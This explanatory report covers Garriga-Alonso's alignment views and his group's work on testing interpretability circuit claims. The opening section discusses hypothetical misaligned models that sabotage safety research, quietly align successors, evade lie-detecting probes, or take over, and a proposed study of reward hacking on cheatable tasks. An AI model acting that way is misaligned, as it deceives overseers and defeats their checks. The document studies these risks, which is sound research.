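Garriga-Alonso's most detailed disagreement was with Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger argued that solving alignment might still take an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and that little evidence so far ruled this out. Garriga-Alonso commented that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. Hubinger agreed that current models are quite well aligned, but replied that a misaligned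 model would not need to take over, because it could quietly align its successor to itself if developers used it for safety research. Garriga-Alonso expected such sabotage to show up in the model's reasoning or when earlier models inspected its work. Hubinger doubted this, because a model might need very little thought to spoil an experiment, for example by flipping a sign.

They also disagreed about what developers could do after catching a misaligned model. Hubinger warned that developers might have no good way to fix it, because training a model against the signal that exposed it could teach it to evade the signal. Garriga-Alonso predicted that such training would largely work without ill effects, though he admitted the prediction was risky. His main evidence, already cited in the essay, was an experiment by Cundy and Gleave (2025). They rewarded a model for satisfying a lie-detecting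 probe, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5% even though they never updated the probe. This is a single result, and Garriga-Alonso thought the instructions in that experiment invited the lie.

Garriga-Alonso also listed what would count most against his view: values that drift from one model to the next, progress that keeps accelerating, or models that seem aligned but falsify safety research without any sign of it in their reasoning. He and Hubinger both thought the current level of effort was working. Hubinger expected the problem to become much harder, while Garriga-Alonso concluded that Anthropic should carry on and that people elsewhere should work on something else.

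### What he offers mentees now

Garriga-Alonso opens his current notice to applicants by claiming that alignment is solved "for models in the current paradigm". He excludes future models, which may train much more heavily on outcomes and keep learning after release, so checks before release would no longer be enough. He therefore proposes experimenting with that kind of training now. In one project, a model would train on faulty programming tasks that reward cheating, but could choose which examples to learn from. The project would test whether the model used that choice to stay honest or to get easy rewards.

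Other projects address conflict between groups of people and their AI systems, which he now considers the larger problem. One would build software that runs a language model with exactly reproducible results, at perhaps 80% of the speed of a popular existing system, so that outsiders could check which model a company is really running. Another would study whether one model can learn to read another's internal states, and whether this would expose lies in games such as Among Us. The interpretability work still on the list is mainly the search for better probes that came out of the Sokoban work.

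## What did the joint work show about testing circuit claims, and who took it up?

Garriga-Alonso and his co-authors showed that a circuit can pass the usual tests and still contain useless parts or give wrong answers on ordinary sentences. They also built small networks with known circuits to grade methods for finding circuits. A large benchmark adopted this idea in 2025, though two of its authors were former mentees of Garriga-Alonso. Others have mostly just cited the work so far.

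### Why circuits need checking

Nobody knows the correct circuit for an ordinary trained network, and even if a proposed circuit is faithful, a different one might be just as faithful. Garriga-Alonso had worked on this problem since his time at Redwood, where he was second author on the 2022 causal scrubbing work. Causal scrubbing uses resample ablation to test whether activations claimed to be irrelevant actually are.

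The problem became more pressing in 2023, when Arthur Conmy, Garriga-Alonso and three others published ACDC, which automates the search for circuits. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It tests each edge, or connection between components, and deletes it if ablating it makes too little difference. Conmy's team checked the results against circuits that people had found by hand, including the one for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small.

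Those circuits could be wrong as well. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the IOI circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Ablating one block of neurons in the first layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, yet the circuit leaves that block out because the researchers who discovered the circuit had not studied the block.

### A flaw in the standard metrics

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found the IOI circuit, had proposed three properties of a good circuit. Let M be the full model and F(C) the score that a circuit C gets on the task when everything else is ablated. The circuit is faithful if |F(C) − F(M)| is small. It is complete if its score stays close to the model's when the same components K are removed from both, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K within C. It is minimal if removing any one component changes the score a lot, at least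 after some set of other components has been removed.

In a 2024 LessWrong post, Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin, whom Garriga-Alonso was mentoring, gave a counterexample in which a model adds the outputs of three components. Component A does the task perfectly by itself, another always outputs −1, and the third always outputs +1. The two constants cancel, so the model scores 1.

Under zero ablation, removing either constant makes the total wrong, so the score falls to 0. Removing A also gives 0. The circuit {A, −1, +1} is therefore minimal, and it is faithful and complete because it is the whole model. But {A} alone also scores 1 and meets all three definitions. The minimality test misses this because it checks whether each component matters, but not whether a group of them could be removed together.

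The definitions have other odd results. The circuit {A, −1} counts as incomplete, but removing a component can make it complete. And if the two constants are treated as a single component, the full circuit is no longer minimal, although nothing in the network has changed.

The example depends on zero ablation. A constant component has the same value on every input, so removing it by resample ablation would have no effect, and {A, −1, +1} would no longer count as minimal. But this also means resample ablation cannot detect constant components, even ones the network needs.

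### Networks with known circuits

Kwa ran into this problem in December 2023 with a network made by Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows the circuit. The network reverses a sequence, and its official circuit has 11 edges, but Kwa's search found a circuit with only 2 that reproduced the output almost perfectly. Kwa suspected a bug and wrote more and more tests before concluding that the 2-edge circuit was correct. One block gave the same output on every valid input, as did the part that encodes positions, so resampling them changed nothing.

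Tracr networks are also unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method that does well on them may do badly on a network that learned its task. Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits and realistic weights. They started from interchange intervention training, a 2022 method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. It pairs each step of a program with a component of the network, replaces both with their values from another input, and penalises the network if its output then differs from the program's.

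Gupta noticed that this method never intervenes on components outside the intended circuit, so it can miss their effects on the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 in one component, but also adds the outputs of two others, which give x and −x. For x = 1, the total is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Replacing the first component's value with its value for x = 4 changes the total to 14, as the program requires, so the network passes. But replacing the second component's value in the same way gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5. In an undated retrospective, Gupta recalls that Garriga-Alonso was incredulous at first.

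Their solution, strict interchange intervention training, adds a penalty for this:

Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(M, b, s, V)).

The sum runs over pairs of inputs b and s. V is a component outside the circuit, IntInv is the network's output on b when V takes its value from s, and y_b is the correct answer for b. To avoid the penalty, the network has to give the correct answer for b no matter which input V's value comes from.

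Gupta and colleagues released 86 small transformers trained this way as InterpBench. One implements a simplified IOI circuit and the other 85 implement Tracr programs. They examined 16 of the 85 closely. With the older training, swapping components outside the circuit often changed the output. With the strict version, swapping any one of these components changed the output at most 9% of the time, and for most components it never did.

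They then scored circuit-finding methods on the same 16 models by how well each separated the true circuit's edges from the rest. ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits found by hand, had shown little difference between the two. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates every edge's effect from gradients averaged over several steps. Edge attribution patching without this averaging did poorly.

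The ranking may partly reflect how the team made the models. The models' gradients were very small, possibly because of the strict training, which would put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. The models are also tiny, and each does only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such easy cases will not work on large models. That is plausible unless the small gradients caused the failure, but success on these models is weak evidence that a method will work on larger ones.

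Zero ablation also gives reason to doubt the circuits. In one of the 16 models, setting the median component outside the circuit to zero changed the output 75% of the time. The strict penalty allows such components to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes, much as in the example with −1 and +1. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

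### Worst cases in published circuits

Even when the correct circuit is unknown, researchers can look for inputs on which a published circuit fails to match the model. Earlier work had mostly reported how well circuits match the model on average, which can hide rare failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three circuits matched the model worst. They tested the IOI circuit; the greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year; and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

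For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 "corrupted" ones, which supplied the values for resample ablation. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. They also tested a million pairs matched as in the original research, where, for example, the two IOI sentences differed only in the names.

| Circuit | Mean, any pairs | Maximum, any pairs | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
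|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In the worst IOI pair, Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model answers "Tiffany", the only other person in the sentence, but the circuit answers "them". For the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit usually predicts "file" in these cases, even though the function it should document has no such parameter. The greater-than circuit matches the model much better. Its worst cases are late years such as 1694, which leave few possible answers, and even then its top answer is the same as the model's.

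The unmatched pairs may make the test too harsh, because they also change the place and the object in the IOI sentences. Joseph Miller and colleagues had independently shown in 2024 that faithfulness scores are not robust. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite that work in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, for the point that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If so, a circuit for choosing between two names need not still work when the place and object change.

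In an appendix, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that Wang's team described a mechanism that detects the repeated name and suppresses it. Neither step depends on the place or the object, so changing those details should not impair the mechanism.

The matched pairs show that the objection is largely right about the averages. The mean for IOI falls by almost nine-tenths when only the names differ. But the maximum is still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and the failures are errors at the task itself. In all ten of the worst matched-pair examples in the paper, the circuit names the giver as the recipient, so that in one of them Jacob gives a necklace to Jacob.

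The authors also noticed that the IOI circuit did especially badly with romantic gifts, and suggested that components outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The unmatched pairs are weak evidence for the pattern. Six of the ten worst involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six repeat the same sentence, and the other four pairs, including the worst, involve a basketball. The matched pairs are better evidence because the ten sentences are all different and seven involve a kiss or a necklace. The authors had no explanation of the mechanism.

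They also worked out how many samples are needed to bound rare failures. To bound the p-th percentile of the divergence from n independent pairs, they sort the results and take the value at rank ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin. This value is too low only if at least that many pairs fall below the true percentile. Each pair does so with probability p, so the binomial distribution gives the risk. With a margin of half a percentage point, 1,736 pairs are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 99% confidence. This doesn't bound the maximum, so there may be worse inputs than those they found.

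### Statistical tests

A circuit can match the model well and still contain unnecessary parts, so Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested several properties separately in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Most of the authors were at Columbia University. Garriga-Alonso is the fifth of eight, and his part in the work is unclear.

They proposed that an ideal circuit performs as well as the model, contains everything the task needs and has no redundant edges. They turned each requirement into a strict test:

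- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once one knocks out the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that one has added to the circuit.

Two Tracr circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The greater-than circuit had been the most reliable of the three in the worst-case tests,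 which suggests that much of it was unnecessary rather than wrong.

These circuits are still far better than chance. In a more lenient test, the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

Knocking out a circuit and measuring the damage was a poor test by itself. When values were resampled from another sentence, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This is because replacing every value gives the model's normal output on the other sentence, while replacing only some mixes values from both sentences.

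Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference, so passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The results also depend on the set-up. One Tracr circuit that passed the minimality test reverses a sequence, the task for which Kwa had needed only 2 of 11 edges. The two studies probably used different kinds of ablation.

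### Who took the work up

The clearest example of adoption is MIB, the 2025 benchmark. Garriga-Alonso is not among its 23 authors, but Gupta and Arcuschin are, and so is Geiger, whose training method InterpBench had extended. MIB mostly scores circuits by how faithfully they reproduce the behaviour of four ordinary language models. Nobody knows the best possible score on those models, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer with a known IOI circuit, closely following InterpBench's method.

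They scored each method on this model by how well it separated true edges from false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing. The best method, a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients, scored 0.81. Another version, which did best overall on the ordinary models, scored only 0.71. Information flow routes, a method that makes no interventions and was usually much worse on the ordinary models, also scored 0.71.

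The most surprising result was for exact patching, which measures the effect of each edge directly. It did best on IOI in GPT-2 but scored 0.28 on the known circuit, below the 0.44 of randomly scored edges. The methods that best reproduce a model's behaviour are therefore not always the best at recovering a known circuit. However, this is one small model, and the team ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. The comparison did not include ACDC.

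Mueller and colleagues also cite work by Shi's and Miller's teams as earlier attempts to make circuit evaluation rigorous. They split faithfulness into two measures of their own rather than adopting Shi's tests. One measure covers components that help the model do the task, and the other covers components with any strong effect. They calculated both over a range of circuit sizes.

An answer key is most useful if there is only one right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) independently tested whether there is only one, using networks small enough to check the possible circuits one by one. One network had learned "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

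This is a problem for InterpBench, because its training puts a chosen circuit into the network but does not rule out others that pass the same tests, such as a smaller circuit inside the chosen one. Méloux and colleagues add that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. They also found fewer explanations in networks that had learned several tasks, so models that learned a single task, like InterpBench's, may be unusually ambiguous.

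*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took these questions to larger models, testing every subset of chosen groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, the kind of conflict that had been a problem for InterpBench.

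According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), which offers stability guarantees, small changes to the examples can produce a substantially different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is more reassuring, because it found that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. It cites Miller's team on the weakness of faithfulness metrics.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cites Shi and colleagues when it explains how researchers evaluate circuits, but the citation doesn't show that anyone else now runs their tests. The paper finds that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily across tasks, while circuits made of single neurons vary between examples of the same task.

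Gupta's own criticism of InterpBench is harsher than anything in these papers. In the retrospective, he calls it elegant but "completely useless", because the method took too long to get working even on Tracr programs and the number of interventions grows out of control in larger models. MIB partly supports his criticism, since its six-layer transformer took 70 hours to train on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. But tests on that model also revealed that exact patching failed on a known circuit, which the tests on GPT-2 had given no reason to expect.
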